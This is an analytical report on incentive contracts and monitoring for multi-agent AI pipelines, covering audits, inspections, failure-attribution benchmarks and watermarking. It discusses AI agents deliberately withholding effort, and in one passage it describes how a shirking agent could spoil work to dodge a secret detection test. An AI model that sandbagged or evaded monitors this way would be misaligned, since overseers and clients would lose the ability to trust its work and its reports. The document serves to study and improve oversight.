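Economists who study how to motivate teams distinguish between detecting that someone has deviated from the plan and identifying who it was. Some detection is essential, because if effort never changes the probability of anything the contract can depend on, no payment will motivate it. But the payer can give all three research agents a reason to work without identifying who deviated, because the contract that promises each of them 7.39 lets the payer withhold money from everyone at once.

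Holmström's partners can't all be fined for a shortfall, because they must share out everything they earn. *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships* (Legros, 1989) traces their difficulty to mimicry, in which every partner could have caused the same shortfall and so nobody can be ruled out. If there is always some partner who could not have caused the shortfall, the others can be made to pay that partner, and fully efficient effort becomes possible.

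Legros also shows how partners can create such situations on purpose. In one example, the output of Mr. 1 and Ms. 2 is the sum of their efforts, and the efficient effort is 1 for each. Mr. 1 usually supplies 1 but occasionally 0, while Ms. 2 usually supplies 1 but occasionally 2, so total output should stay between 1 and 3. If it falls below 1, Ms. 2 must have cut back while Mr. 1 was idle, and she can be fined. If it rises above 3, Mr. 1 must have supplied more than he was supposed to.

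Legros and Matthews (1993) prove that a large class of partnerships can come close to efficiency in this way, with only one partner having to take an inefficient action with a small probability. How close they can come depends on how large a loss the partners can bear. If Mr. 1 is idle less often, a cut in effort by Ms. 2 is detected less often, so the fine has to be larger.

They also find that some partnerships can be fully efficient without any such device, including those with a "Leontief" technology, in which output depends on the scarcest input. If one partner cuts back, output falls as far as it would if all of them had cut back equally. The team therefore loses at least as much as all the partners together could save by cutting back, so a suitable division of the output can deter each of them.

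These examples assume that output depends on effort alone. When luck also matters, the partners have to compare probabilities. In *Linear Inequality Methods to Enforce Partnerships under Uncertainty*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet review a condition called *pairwise identifiability*, which requires one partner's deviation to change the outcome probabilities differently from another's. They show that if a team has two partners who each either work or shirk, three possible outcomes are almost always enough to make some pair of partners distinguishable.

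A pass/fail result has only two outcomes, so deviations by different agents can differ only in how much they change the chance of a pass. An analysis agent that sometimes withholds effort can therefore be indistinguishable from a search agent that always does.

Distinguishing more outcomes doesn't help if the outcomes depend only on how many agents worked. A client who graded reports from one to ten still couldn't tell identical agents apart if search errors and analysis errors lowered the grade in the same way. The client would learn more by recording how a report was wrong.

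### Why it can be enough to know who is innocent

Suppose the client classifies each report as good, containing a wrong figure, or garbled. Careless search or analysis leads to wrong figures, while careless writing leads to garbled text. If wrong figures become more common and garbled text does not, the client can rule out the writing agent but can't tell whether search or analysis is responsible.

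Rahman and Obara (2010) show in *Mediated Partnerships* that identifying an innocent member can be enough for a partnership to punish a deviator. They call a deviation *attributable* if the group could behave in some way under which the statistics would show at least one member to be innocent. The partners can then take money from everyone still under suspicion and give it to the innocent member. This punishes the deviator without identifying them and keeps the budget balanced.

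Their partnerships use a mediator, a person or machine that gives each member confidential instructions. The mediator can have the group behave one way to expose one kind of deviation and another way to expose a different kind.

*Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring* (Miller, 1997) gets a similar result by having one agent report on another. Suppose the writing agent can see whether the search agent worked, and the three agents share the price of the report. If output falls short, the writing agent gets the same small share whatever it says. The rest goes to the search agent if the writing agent says it worked, and to the analysis agent if the writing agent says it held back. The writing agent then has no reason to lie, and neither of the others can profit by holding back. Miller proves that any partnership of three or more can achieve efficient effort without large fines, as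 long as one partner can observe at least one other. But this result also assumes that output depends on effort alone. In the research pipeline, 14.3% of reports would fail by bad luck, and each time the rule would deny pay to an agent that had done its work.

Obara and Rahman's earlier paper covers the case where the result depends partly on luck and has only two possible outcomes. Radner, Myerson and Maskin had shown in 1986 that sharing rules based on output alone cannot come close to efficiency in this case. Obara and Rahman's solution is a "secret principal". On most jobs, the mediator tells everyone to work and the members pay each other nothing. Occasionally it picks one member at random and secretly tells that member to shirk. If the result is good anyway, the chosen member must pay each of the others.

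The chosen member was told to shirk, so it can't be shirking secretly and can act as the outside payer for that job. The others don't know whether anyone has been chosen, so they work every time in the hope of being paid.

If the mediator chose one of the three research agents on 5% of jobs, that agent would have to pay each of the other two about 260 for a good report, when effort costs only 1. Limited liability rules out such large payments. Obara and Rahman acknowledge that secret contracts are also vulnerable to collusion.

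A payer could still use the secret instruction to find a shirker without trusted substitutes. Suppose the search agent is already holding back, so the chain succeeds 72.2% of the time. If the payer secretly asks the analysis or writing agent to use its cheap model, the success rate falls to 60.8%. If the payer asks the search agent instead, the rate stays the same. With about 125 reports for each agent under this instruction, the payer would identify the shirker 95% of the time. A shirker that understood the test could avoid detection by spoiling some of its work whenever it received the instruction.

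## What it is worth to observe steps or effort

Finding a shirking agent from final results alone can take hundreds of reports. A client with access to the pipeline could instead hire an expert to judge each step, or an inspector to look at how each agent did its work. Either would make the shirker easier to find, but wouldn't necessarily reduce what the client pays for effort. In a strict chain, even an expert who judges every step correctly doesn't change the agents' expected pay.

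### One rule for comparing signals

The payer can tie a component's pay to any signal it can observe, such as a good final report, a successful step or a passed inspection. Suppose the signal appears with probability *a* if the component works and *b* if it holds back. The cost of relying on that signal follows from the same reasoning as the payment formula:

1. The component prefers to work if pa − c ≥ pb, so the smallest promise that gets effort is p = c/(a − b).
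2. The payer pays it with probability *a*, so expected pay is ca/(a − b).
3. Subtracting the cost of effort leaves a rent of cb/(a − b).
4. With L = a/b, this becomes

rent = c/(L − 1)

L is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the signal when the component worked divided by its probability when it did not. Nothing else about the signal affects the rent. A signal that appears 90% of the time with effort and 45% without leaves the same rent as one that appears 2% of the time with effort and 1% without, although the payment promised for the rarer signal has to be 45 times as large.

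The derivation assumes that the component responds only to its average pay, that the payer cannot fine it, and that it either works or doesn't. It also assumes that the payer knows *a* and *b* and that the other components are working.

If the payer sees several signals, it should pay only for the combination with the highest ratio L = *a*/*b*, where *a* is the probability of that combination when the component makes an effort and *b* is the probability when it doesn't. A dollar promised for a combination costs the payer *a* on average and adds *a* − *b* to the component's incentive. Each dollar the payer expects to spend therefore adds 1 − 1/L, which is greatest where L is greatest. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014) prove this for one agent in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* and conclude that an extra signal has value only if it changes the highest ratio.

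Their result qualifies a well-known principle, due to Holmström and others, that a contract should use every signal that carries information about effort. In one example, a signal helps to tell bad luck from shirking after bad output but adds no information after good output. The principal gains nothing from the signal, because it already pays the agent nothing after bad output and can't pay less.

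### Step results in a chain and among backups

In the three-agent research pipeline, the report is good with probability 0.857 if the search agent works and 0.722 if it doesn't, a ratio of 1.1875. The search step succeeds with probability 0.95 or 0.80, which gives the same ratio. In any strict chain, the chance that the other tasks succeed multiplies both probabilities and cancels, so the final output and the step have the same ratio, L = δ/γ.

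The rent is therefore 5.33 and expected pay is 6.33 under either contract. If the client pays for successful steps, the payment promised to each agent falls from 7.39 to 6.67, but the client has to make it in 95% of jobs instead of 86%. Using both signals doesn't help, since a good report already implies that every step succeeded.

The rule also explains why Feldman and colleagues found that monitoring saved the sender nothing in their packet network. In that network γ is zero, so L is already infinite without monitoring.

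By contrast, when all three agents attempt the same task as backups for one another, a good final result is only 1.000375 times as likely if a given agent works as if it doesn't, and expected pay is about 2,666. The agent's own result is still 1.1875 times as likely to be good if it works, so paying for that result instead lowers expected pay to 6.33. With a majority vote among three agents, the same change lowers expected pay from about 70 to 6.33.

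Seeing step results greatly reduces the price of effort, but the payer may not want to buy it, because three idle backups already succeed 99.2% of the time. With step results, paying for effort from one backup is worthwhile only if a good result is worth more than about 1,060 times the cost of that effort. The threshold is 27,700 times the cost without step results, and 167 times if the payer can see effort directly.

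All of this assumes that the expert judges steps correctly. Suppose the expert approves 90% of sound steps and 20% of faulty ones. An agent that works then earns approval 86.5% of the time, and one that doesn't earns it 76% of the time. The ratio of these approval rates drops to 1.14, and expected pay rises to 8.24. A client who paid on this expert's verdicts instead of the final report would pay more for effort in a strict chain, but still much less in the redundant system.

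### What step results still buy in a chain

Paying for step results does make each agent's incentive independent of what the others do. An agent that receives 6.67 whenever its own step succeeds has reason to work even if it expects the other two to withhold effort.

Without step results, the client has to pay more for the same assurance. The unequal promises that rule out the bad equilibrium cost an expected 22.8 per report in total, compared with 19.0 for payment by step. *Monitoring Teams* (Halac, Kremer and Winter, 2024) studies this problem when a principal can divide the agents into a limited number of groups and observe whether everyone in each group succeeded. If working only needs to be one of several equilibria, the grouping doesn't affect the cost. If working has to be the only equilibrium, the principal should use as many groups as possible, all of equal size.

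The saving grows quickly as the chain gets longer. The table shows the model's results for ten agents, using the example's δ, γ and effort cost.

| Groups whose joint success the payer can see | Total expected pay that makes working the only equilibrium |
|---|---|
| One group of ten | 155 |
| A group of nine and a single agent | 131 |
| Two groups of five | 92 |
| Ten single agents | 63 |

A payer who trusted the agents to settle on working would pay 63 in every row. One well-placed check in the middle of the chain therefore removes more than two-thirds of the extra amount a payer without that trust must pay.

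Halac and colleagues also consider agents who work in a fixed order, so each group must consist of consecutive agents. Most pipelines fit this case, since the natural place to check is where one agent hands its work to the next. The principal tends to put agents whose effort costs more in smaller groups, because they need more assurance that the others will work.

Agents that can see one another's effort may do some of the monitoring themselves. Gershkov and Winter (2015), in *Formal versus informal monitoring in teams*, find that peer monitoring can replace monitoring by the principal when the agents' efforts strengthen one another, as in a strict chain. When the agents' efforts are substitutes, peer monitoring doesn't change how much the principal should monitor.

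Payment by step is also steadier. When pay depends on the final report, a given agent completes its own step successfully but goes unpaid in 9% of jobs. The standard deviation of its pay per job is 2.58, compared with 1.45 under payment by step. In a chain of ten agents, the standard deviation rises to 5.19 under the final-report contract but stays at 1.45 under payment by step. An agent that dislikes risk would accept lower average pay for steadier income, so observing step results could save the client money after all.

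The most practical use of step results may be finding and fixing failures, rather than setting pay. A client who knows that the analysis step failed can have it redone and keep the search results. Step results also expose an agent that always holds back effort much sooner. If the client flags any agent whose step fails at least six times in 40 reports, it has an 84% chance of catching such an agent and a risk of about 4% or less of wrongly accusing anyone. Replacing agents one at a time took about 640 reports to reach similar reliability.

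### Checking how the work was done

An effort check examines how the work was done, not the result. An inspector might check whether the search agent opened the papers it cites, or whether the analysis agent recomputed the figure. Suppose the check passes 95% of diligent work and 50% of lazy work. Then L = 1.9, the rent is 1.11 and expected pay is 2.11, a third of what the agent receives under either contract on results.

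The check achieves this even though it misses half of the lazy work, because results are such weak evidence of effort when γ is 0.80. Passing lazy work raises the rent, while failing diligent work raises the payment that the payer must promise. A stricter inspector who passes only 50% of diligent work but 5% of lazy work has a ratio of 10, which cuts the rent to 0.11. Vendors might still refuse a check that leaves half of their diligent work unpaid.

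*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) studies the same difficulty among people who label data for training language models. The company can monitor an annotator using experts or the annotator's own consistency. Both methods give it a noisy pass or fail, and it has to decide how to turn that result into pay.

For setting pay, it is usually better to inspect good reports than bad ones. If the client pays an agent only when the report is good and the agent passes the 95%/50% check, the two ratios multiply to 2.26, assuming the check's errors don't depend on whether the report is good. The rent falls to 0.80. A bad report with a passed check has a ratio of 0.97, so it is slightly more likely to come from an agent that held back, and paying for it would weaken the incentive to work. Inspecting bad reports would lower the cost of effort only if diligent work passed the check at least 2.3 times as often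 as lazy work. The client may still want to investigate bad reports to repair them.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies when a payer who has seen a cheap, rough signal of the quality of an AI provider's output should pay for a better one. In the first test, the provider could secretly use any of three OpenAI models to answer questions. The cheap signal was whether the answer was longer than 250 characters, and the expensive one was a human comparison with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. An answer that won the comparison was worth $2 to the payer.

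The best contract inspected only short answers and paid $0.47 for those that won. It paid $0.03 for long answers without inspecting them. The payer kept an average of $1.00 per question, 14% more than under the best contract that couldn't choose when to inspect. This gain depends on the assumed value of a good answer and the price of human judgment. The provider in this test was a single firm whose answers the payer could grade one by one.

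Their second experiment used software repairs, with two initial tests and eight further ones. When tests were cheap, the best contract required the further tests if the code had passed both initial ones, which fits the argument for inspecting good results. As tests became more expensive, the best contract instead required the further tests if the code had failed both initial ones, and finally it required no further tests.

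### Why rare inspections look almost free

In a footnote, Babaioff and colleagues point out that a payer can remove the rent completely if it observes an agent's effort with any probability *q* above zero. The payer pays *c/q* when an inspection confirms effort and nothing otherwise, where *c* is the agent's cost of effort. An agent that works receives *c* on average, which exactly covers its cost. An agent that holds back is never paid because no inspection can confirm its effort, which also makes the likelihood ratio infinite.

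If the client in the example inspected 10% of jobs, it would pay an agent 10 for each inspection passed. If it inspected 1%, it would pay 100. Inspecting less often reduces what the client spends on inspectors, while the rent stays at zero. Saig and colleagues prove that no contract is therefore best for the payer, because it can always gain by inspecting a little less often and promising a little more.

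No real vendor would accept a contract that pays only after very rare inspections. At one job a month and a 1% inspection rate, a vendor would wait more than eight years on average for its first payment. The client also has a reason to cheat by skipping inspections, because it owes 100 after an inspection and nothing otherwise. It may also not have enough money to pay the promised sum.

Inspectors' mistakes also undermine the result, but in a different way. If the inspector uses the 95%/50% check on a tenth of jobs, an agent is paid for 9.5% of jobs when it works and 5% when it doesn't. The ratio is still 1.9 and the rent is still 1.11. Inspecting less often saves money on inspections, however accurate they are, but the rent falls only if the inspector becomes more accurate.

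Saig and colleagues offer two restrictions, either of which ensures that a best contract exists again. The first is that the payer cannot commit to an inspection rate, so the provider will believe that inspections are random only if the payer is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. The second is that inspection can reduce pay but never raise it. Random inspection can still beat a fixed policy under either restriction.

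Ezra, Leonardi and Russo (2024), in *Contracts with Inspections*, adopt a rule of the second kind, under which the principal pays for success unless it catches the agent deviating from the agreed action. In their example, success is worth 1 to the principal. A good job costs the agent 0.35 and always succeeds, a mediocre job costs 0.10 and succeeds half the time, and doing nothing succeeds a tenth of the time. Checking whether the agent did the good job costs the principal 0.10.

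| Inspection policy | Promise for success | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Always | 0.35 | 0.550 |
| In 1/3 of jobs, at random | 0.375 | 0.592 |

Without inspection, the principal must pay 0.50 to make the good job as attractive as the mediocre one. If it inspects a third of jobs, promising 0.375 is enough to make the good job as attractive as either alternative. Ezra and colleagues give an inspection rate of 3/7 and a promise of 0.35, but on those terms the agent would earn nothing from the good job and 0.02 from doing no work and hoping to escape inspection.

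### Audits in a team

Eidenbenz and Schmid (2009), in *Combinatorial agency with audits*, add audits to the team model of Babaioff and colleagues. The principal audits a random selection of the agents it pays, at a cost of κ each, and an audit reveals for certain whether the agent worked. If the project succeeds, every agent receives its promised payment unless an audit caught it shirking.

If π is the chance of an audit, an agent that holds back keeps its payment only when the project succeeds anyway *and* nobody audits it. The likelihood ratio is therefore the old one divided by 1 − π. For the research pipeline this gives:

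| Audits per report | L | Rent per agent | Total rent | Rent saved by the last audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.19 | 5.33 | 16.0 | – |
| 1 | 1.78 | 1.28 | 3.84 | 12.2 |
| 2 | 3.56 | 0.39 | 1.17 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Infinite | 0 | 0 | 1.17 |

The first audit removes three-quarters of the rent. Adding it to every report is worthwhile if it costs less than 12.2, while adding a third is worthwhile only if an audit costs less than 1.17. A single audit has an even larger effect among backups, where it lowers each agent's rent from about 2,665 to 2.

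Eidenbenz and Schmid also derive the best share of agents to audit in a strict chain:

1 + √(δc/(γκ)) − δ/γ

The payer audits everyone if this exceeds 1 and nobody if it is negative. If an audit costs five times as much as effort, the formula gives 30%, or about nine audits for every ten reports. A payer who can skip the audit on some reports should still audit at least a few, as long as an audit costs less than 33.8.

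In strict chains, the payer still buys effort from every agent or from none, but audits make effort worth buying at a lower report value. With one audit per report at a cost of 5, effort from all three research agents becomes worthwhile when a good report is worth 34, rather than 55 without audits. Some projects are therefore profitable only with audits. In a chain where γ is zero, audits are a waste of money, for the same reason as in the packet network.

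The assumption that an audit reveals effort with certainty is the weak point for language models. A signed record from the model's host might establish which model ran, but audits that rely on returned text pass some lazy agents and fail some diligent ones. It is even harder to certify that an agent properly checked a source. Because audits miss some lazy agents, the rent stays above zero even if the payer audits every job.

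### Who does the inspecting

An inspector may itself be an agent with reasons to skimp on effort. In a scheme from *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026), the principal occasionally gives one agent a colleague's task in place of its own and compares the two answers. This costs the principal little more than perfect verification would, and the extra spending gives the monitoring agent a strict incentive to work. In an AI pipeline, the comparison would be much less informative if both agents ran on the same model, because they could give the same wrong answer.

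Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, examines a supervisor that the designer has to pay. The model differs from the ones above in almost every respect. Agents choose any amount of effort, their efforts simply add up, and they dislike risk. Ray suggests that for software this could stand for the danger that a low payoff exhausts an agent's budget and shuts it down. The designer sees one noisy measure of the team's total effort and pays each agent a fixed sum plus a bonus per unit of that measure. For a team of *n*, the best bonus is

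b = P/(1 + rcG(n)σ²)

where P is the price of a unit of output, r is the agents' dislike of risk, c sets how costly their effort is, and G(n)σ² is the variance of the noise, which grows faster than the team does.

If the team's size is fixed, a noisier measure calls for a weaker bonus. A designer who can also choose the size responds to noise mostly by changing the size. For example, if the variance grows with the square of the team's size, the best bonus is half the price of output at any noise level, and the designer halves the team when σ² quadruples.

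Ray then adds a supervisor whose hidden work makes the measure more precise. The supervisor's bonus depends on the same measure, so it monitors to make its own pay steadier. This also steadies the workers' pay, so the designer can compensate them less for risk. A supervisor is worth more when output is valuable, the workers are good and the supervisor's own costs are low. It is worth hiring only when noise is moderate. When there is little noise, a simple automatic monitor is enough, and when there is a lot, motivating the supervisor costs too much.

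The supervisor's reason for monitoring is specific to this model. A risk-neutral supervisor would not monitor, and the paper doesn't test whether AI agents behave as if they are risk-averse. The advice to shrink the team also has limited use in a strict chain, where removing an agent leaves its task undone. A designer could give two tasks to one agent, but that would also change δ, γ and the cost of effort.

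### Expected pay by system and observation

The table gives the expected pay per component that makes it an equilibrium for all three to exert effort in the running example, where effort costs 1. It excludes the cost of observation. The two rows that use the fallible check assume its errors are independent of the results.

| What the payer observes | Strict chain | Majority vote | Redundant system |
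|---|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 6.33 | 70 | 2,666 |
| Each component's own step result | 6.33 | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| Final result, plus a perfect audit of one random component per job | 2.28 | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| An effort check that passes 95% of diligent and 50% of lazy work | 2.11 | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| The same check and each component's own step result | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Perfect inspection at any rate, with pay only for confirmed effort | 1 | 1 | 1 |

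## How accurately run records identify the failing component

The calculations on step results assumed an expert who could tell which step of a job had failed. That expert is increasingly a language model that reads the *run record*, the log of what each component received, produced and did. Researchers use the term *failure attribution* for identifying the component, and often the step, that caused a failed result. On naturally occurring failures, the better systems of 2026 identify the right component roughly two-thirds of the time and the right step between a quarter and just over half the time. Even when the identification is correct, the payer learns only where the job went wrong and still doesn't know whether the component held back effort.

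### The question the benchmarks ask

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) posed the problem in the form that most later work has adopted, and introduced a benchmark for it called Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 records of failed attempts to answer questions that require web browsing, reading files and calculation. In 126 of them, a program assembled the team, and these records have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. For each record, three experts agreed on one responsible component and one *decisive error*.

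The definition of a decisive error is a counterfactual test:

1. Take a failed run and pick a step where a component made a mistake.
2. Replace the mistake with a correct action and leave all earlier steps as they were.
3. Let the later steps follow correctly from the correction.
4. If the run would now have succeeded, the mistake was decisive.
5. If several mistakes pass the test, blame the earliest.

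Suppose the search agent in the research pipeline picks an outdated paper, and the analysis agent then misreads a table in it. Correcting the misreading still leaves an outdated figure in the report, so only the search error counts as decisive. This rule makes sense for someone who wants to repair the system, but a payer who used it to dock pay would not penalize any component for a mistake that followed another component's.

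The rule gives odder results in a redundant system. If three backup agents attempt the same task and all fail, correcting any one of them would have made the task succeed. All three errors therefore count as decisive, and the benchmark attributes the failure to whichever agent went first.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later benchmark called TraceElephant, defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier has the job of catching such errors, the run is still recoverable until the verifier lets the fact through, so the verifier is at fault under this definition. Under Who&When's rule, the agent that invented the fact would normally be at fault. Two careful readers applying different rules can therefore agree on everything that happened in a run and still name different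 components. A payer who plans to act on such verdicts should agree on the rule with the vendors beforehand.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the judge, the model that reads the record and assigns blame. It identified the right component most often, 53.5% of the time, when it read the whole record at once. It identified the decisive step most often when it went through the record one step at a time and stopped at the first apparent mistake, but even then it was right only 14.2% of the time. On the short records, a random guess finds the right component 29% of the time and the decisive step 19%. GPT-4o found the decisive step less often than a random guess would when it read these records all at once. On the longest records, all three methods they tested found almost none of the decisive steps.

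The judge did better when an approximate answer was enough. When it read a whole Magentic-One record at once, it came within five steps of the decisive error 43% of the time. It also did better in the aggregate. Across all the Magentic-One failures, it blamed the web-browsing agent most often under every method, as the experts did. That could help a client who buys many reports and wants to know which component to replace. This agreement is weak evidence, though, because a judge that always blamed the web-browsing agent would agree with the experts too.

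### What a fuller record adds

The records in Who&When show what each agent produced but leave out what it received: its instructions, the messages it could see and the material the system added to its prompt. Without these inputs, a reader often can't tell whether an agent ignored a source or never got it. Chen and colleagues estimate that, for this reason, developers could not reliably assign blame in at least 21% of the Who&When cases.

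TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs from three systems, which are Magentic-One; the automatic team-builder that produced most of Who&When; and SWE-Agent, a single programming agent whose planning and tool-using modules count as components. Each record includes the task, the agents' prompts and tools, the system's code, and the full input and output of every step. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the record and measured how much GPT-4o's accuracy in locating the failure fell. They let GPT-4o look up individual steps and gave it the correct answer to the task or, for programming, the test results.

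| What the judge can see | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record, and it can replay the run | 67% | 33% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record without the description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| Full record without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Going from outputs alone to the full record raises accuracy by 12 percentage points for identifying the component and 13 for identifying the step. (Chen and colleagues describe the second gain as 76%, the relative increase from 17% to 30%.) Inputs help more than the system description in finding the step. Without the right answer, accuracy on the full record falls to 59% for components and 26% for steps. This condition is closer to that of a client who suspects that a figure is wrong but doesn't know the true one.

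Replay adds surprisingly little, given that it comes closest to carrying out the counterfactual test. The judge names up to three suspect steps. The method then reruns the system up to each one and changes the input there to steer the agent away from the supposed mistake. The judge checks the next three steps for signs of improvement. Chen and colleagues did not let the runs finish, partly because many failures came from the design of the system, so even a good correction might not lead to success.

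Luck also makes it harder to identify the failing component. In the research pipeline, if somebody corrects the search agent's error and the other two agents redo their work with full effort, the report comes out right 90% of the time (0.95²). If both hold back, it comes out right 64% of the time. Correcting a step therefore saves the run only with some probability, and a single replay can mislead. The benchmarks avoid this problem by relying on experts' judgment of what would have happened.

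Earlier errors are also harder to trace. In Magentic-One, the judge correctly identified 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan or wrong assumption may not show until much later, whereas a late mistake tends to leave a visible contradiction nearby. In the research pipeline, this would make the search agent's errors the hardest to trace to it.

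### Newer models and methods

Two methods published in October 2026 follow errors from step to step instead of asking a judge for an immediate verdict. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) start from the step where the failure becomes visible and trace backwards through the information it relied on. A language model then follows that trail forward and identifies where an error enters, spreads or gets corrected. It separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. From these findings, it lists at most four suspects. For each one, it reasons about whether a minimal repair would have prevented the failure, but does not run the repair.

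The other method, *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), focuses on handoffs between steps. In one example, a program correctly identifies Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. A later agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake goes into the final answer. A graph of which agents used whose work would link the two steps without showing which was at fault. BLADE first estimates which earlier steps each step depended on. It then examines the most likely links and classifies each by whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully, misread it, passed on an inherited error, or repaired one. The final verdict is based on both these findings and the whole record, and may differ from the findings.

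The models themselves have also improved. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five recent closed models directly on the Who&When task. The table compares their results with those of the two new methods and with the original GPT-4o result, where the model read the whole record at once and wasn't given the correct answer. Each cell gives component accuracy, then step accuracy.

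| Judge | Tested by | Short records | Long records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole record at once | Zhang and colleagues | 51% / 14% | 53% / 4% |
| GPT-4o with error-propagation modelling | Liao and colleagues | 67% / 50% | 74% / 33% |
| Jev with BLADE | Guo and colleagues | 67% / 54% | 59% / 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked directly | Zheng and colleagues | 62% / 51% | 57% / 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | Zheng and colleagues | 65% / 52% | 68% / 36% |
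| Claude Sonnet 5, asked directly | Zheng and colleagues | 57% / 43% | 68% / 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | Zheng and colleagues | 62% / 46% | 79% / 39% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Zheng and colleagues | 67% / 51% | 82% / 36% |

A strong 2026 model with a plain prompt now does about as well as an elaborate method built on GPT-4o. The differences between the recent models mean little. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long records, so one long record would be equal to 3.6 percentage points, and the best and worst step accuracies on long records would differ by four records. None of these studies combined the newest closed models with the newest methods. Liao and colleagues tried three newer open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7, and all three found the right step less often than GPT-4o did.

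BLADE runs on Jev, a model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Guo and colleagues rebuilt seven competing methods on Jev so that all eight would have the same judge. BLADE found the right step at least as often as every other method on each of five sets of records. But rebuilding may have made some of the competing methods less accurate. Liao and colleagues list one of them, FALAT, at 29% step accuracy on the long Who&When records, while the Jev version reached 21%.

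Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Guo and colleagues put the model cost of running BLADE on all 1,228 of their records at about $1.90. By comparison, the three experts behind Who&When spent 84 hours on 184 records, or about 27 minutes per record.

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether weak judges fail to locate the error or locate it but don't report it. On each of seven small open models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters), they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. On the short records, the probes found the decisive step 37–48% of the time, while the models' own answers were correct 11–24% of the time, even with the best of three prompts. A further intervention raised the models' own accuracy to 22–38% by finding the parts of the network that attend to the failing step and feeding the step they select into the parts that write the answer.

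Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models' internal states contain information that their answers leave out. But a probe is trained on the experts' labels, so its results may partly reflect how those experts tend to assign blame. The technique also needs access to a model's internals, which a client who rents a closed model doesn't have.

### Why injected errors are easier to find

Guo and colleagues' results were much better on one benchmark than on another. BLADE found 31–54% of decisive steps in Who&When, where the failures arose naturally, and 57–81% in Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark built by inserting an error into one step of each run. The gap may partly reflect differences in the systems and tasks, but an inserted error can also leave traces unrelated to its content, which may make it easier to find.

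*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows how strong such traces can be. In two other Who&When Pro systems, which record the agents' reasoning, a simple word-counting classifier picked out 95–100% of the faulty steps when it saw only the reasoning in one step at a time. It should be impossible to recognise that an agent has contradicted an earlier step without reading that step. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored 56–59% when they read whole runs from one of those systems.

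In that same system, recorded reasoning stopped at the error in 310 of 311 runs, because the agent wrote none after the insertion. Xu and Gao trained two small models as judges on the benchmark's labels, and both scored nearly 100%. They then added ordinary reasoning text to the steps after the error, without changing the error itself. The trained judges' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points, while those of the untrained judges they tested fell by at most 9. A payer who bought a specialised judge based on its benchmark score could end up with one that attributes failures to the wrong vendor on real jobs.

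A third benchmark, AFTraj, mixes injected and natural failures. A classifier that is given only the current turn ties with GPT-4.1 at 50.3% overall, but it finds 66% of injected errors and 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 finds 48% and 55%. The overall score is the wrong one for a payer to use, because a payer deals with natural failures.

Before testing, Guo and colleagues removed the giveaways they knew about. In the Magentic-One part of Who&When Pro, for example, comparing each instruction with the orchestrator's log would otherwise have exposed the inserted step in 636 of 811 runs. Subtler traces in the wording may remain, so the results on Who&When itself are the safer guide to what a payer can expect.

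### When only the final text survives

Many clients will never see a run record. A vendor may keep its logs private, or somebody may paste the finished text into an email and lose the link to the logs. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested attribution without information about who wrote what. They gave every agent in the short Who&When records the same name, "Agent". Component accuracy fell to 4% when the judge read the whole record at once, and to zero under the two other methods.

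Those figures partly overstate the loss, since a judge can hardly name the right agent when the names have been removed. Step accuracy fell less, to between 3% and 10%. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the accuracies given for intact records are identical to those Zhang and colleagues obtained with GPT-4o, while the appendix lists a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the judge.

Their remedy is to hide a signature in each agent's choice of words. At every position, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score and then picks the next token at random, with higher scores making a token likelier. The method adjusts those scores slightly:

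1. Each agent receives a secret key, and a registry records which key belongs to which agent.
2. Before each pick, the key and the preceding token together determine a shuffled order of the vocabulary.
3. The key also fixes a wave-like pattern of small increases and decreases. The method lays this pattern along the shuffled order and adds it to the scores.
4. The agent picks its next token from the adjusted scores. The shuffle then changes, because the preceding token has changed.

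When "rose" and "increased" suit a sentence equally well, the writing agent's key might make "rose" slightly likelier after one word and "increased" slightly likelier after another. A reader won't notice these small preferences, and no single word proves anything, but over a long passage they add up to evidence.

To read the marks, an auditor needs the text and the registry:

1. For every token and every key, the auditor rebuilds the shuffle and looks up whether that key would have raised or lowered the token's score.
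2. The auditor averages these values over a sliding window of 64 tokens, or about 50 words. The key of the agent that wrote the passage gives a clearly positive average, and the others stay near zero.
3. Where the leading key's margin over the runner-up shifts, the auditor marks a boundary between agents.
4. Each passage goes to the agent whose key scores highest in it.

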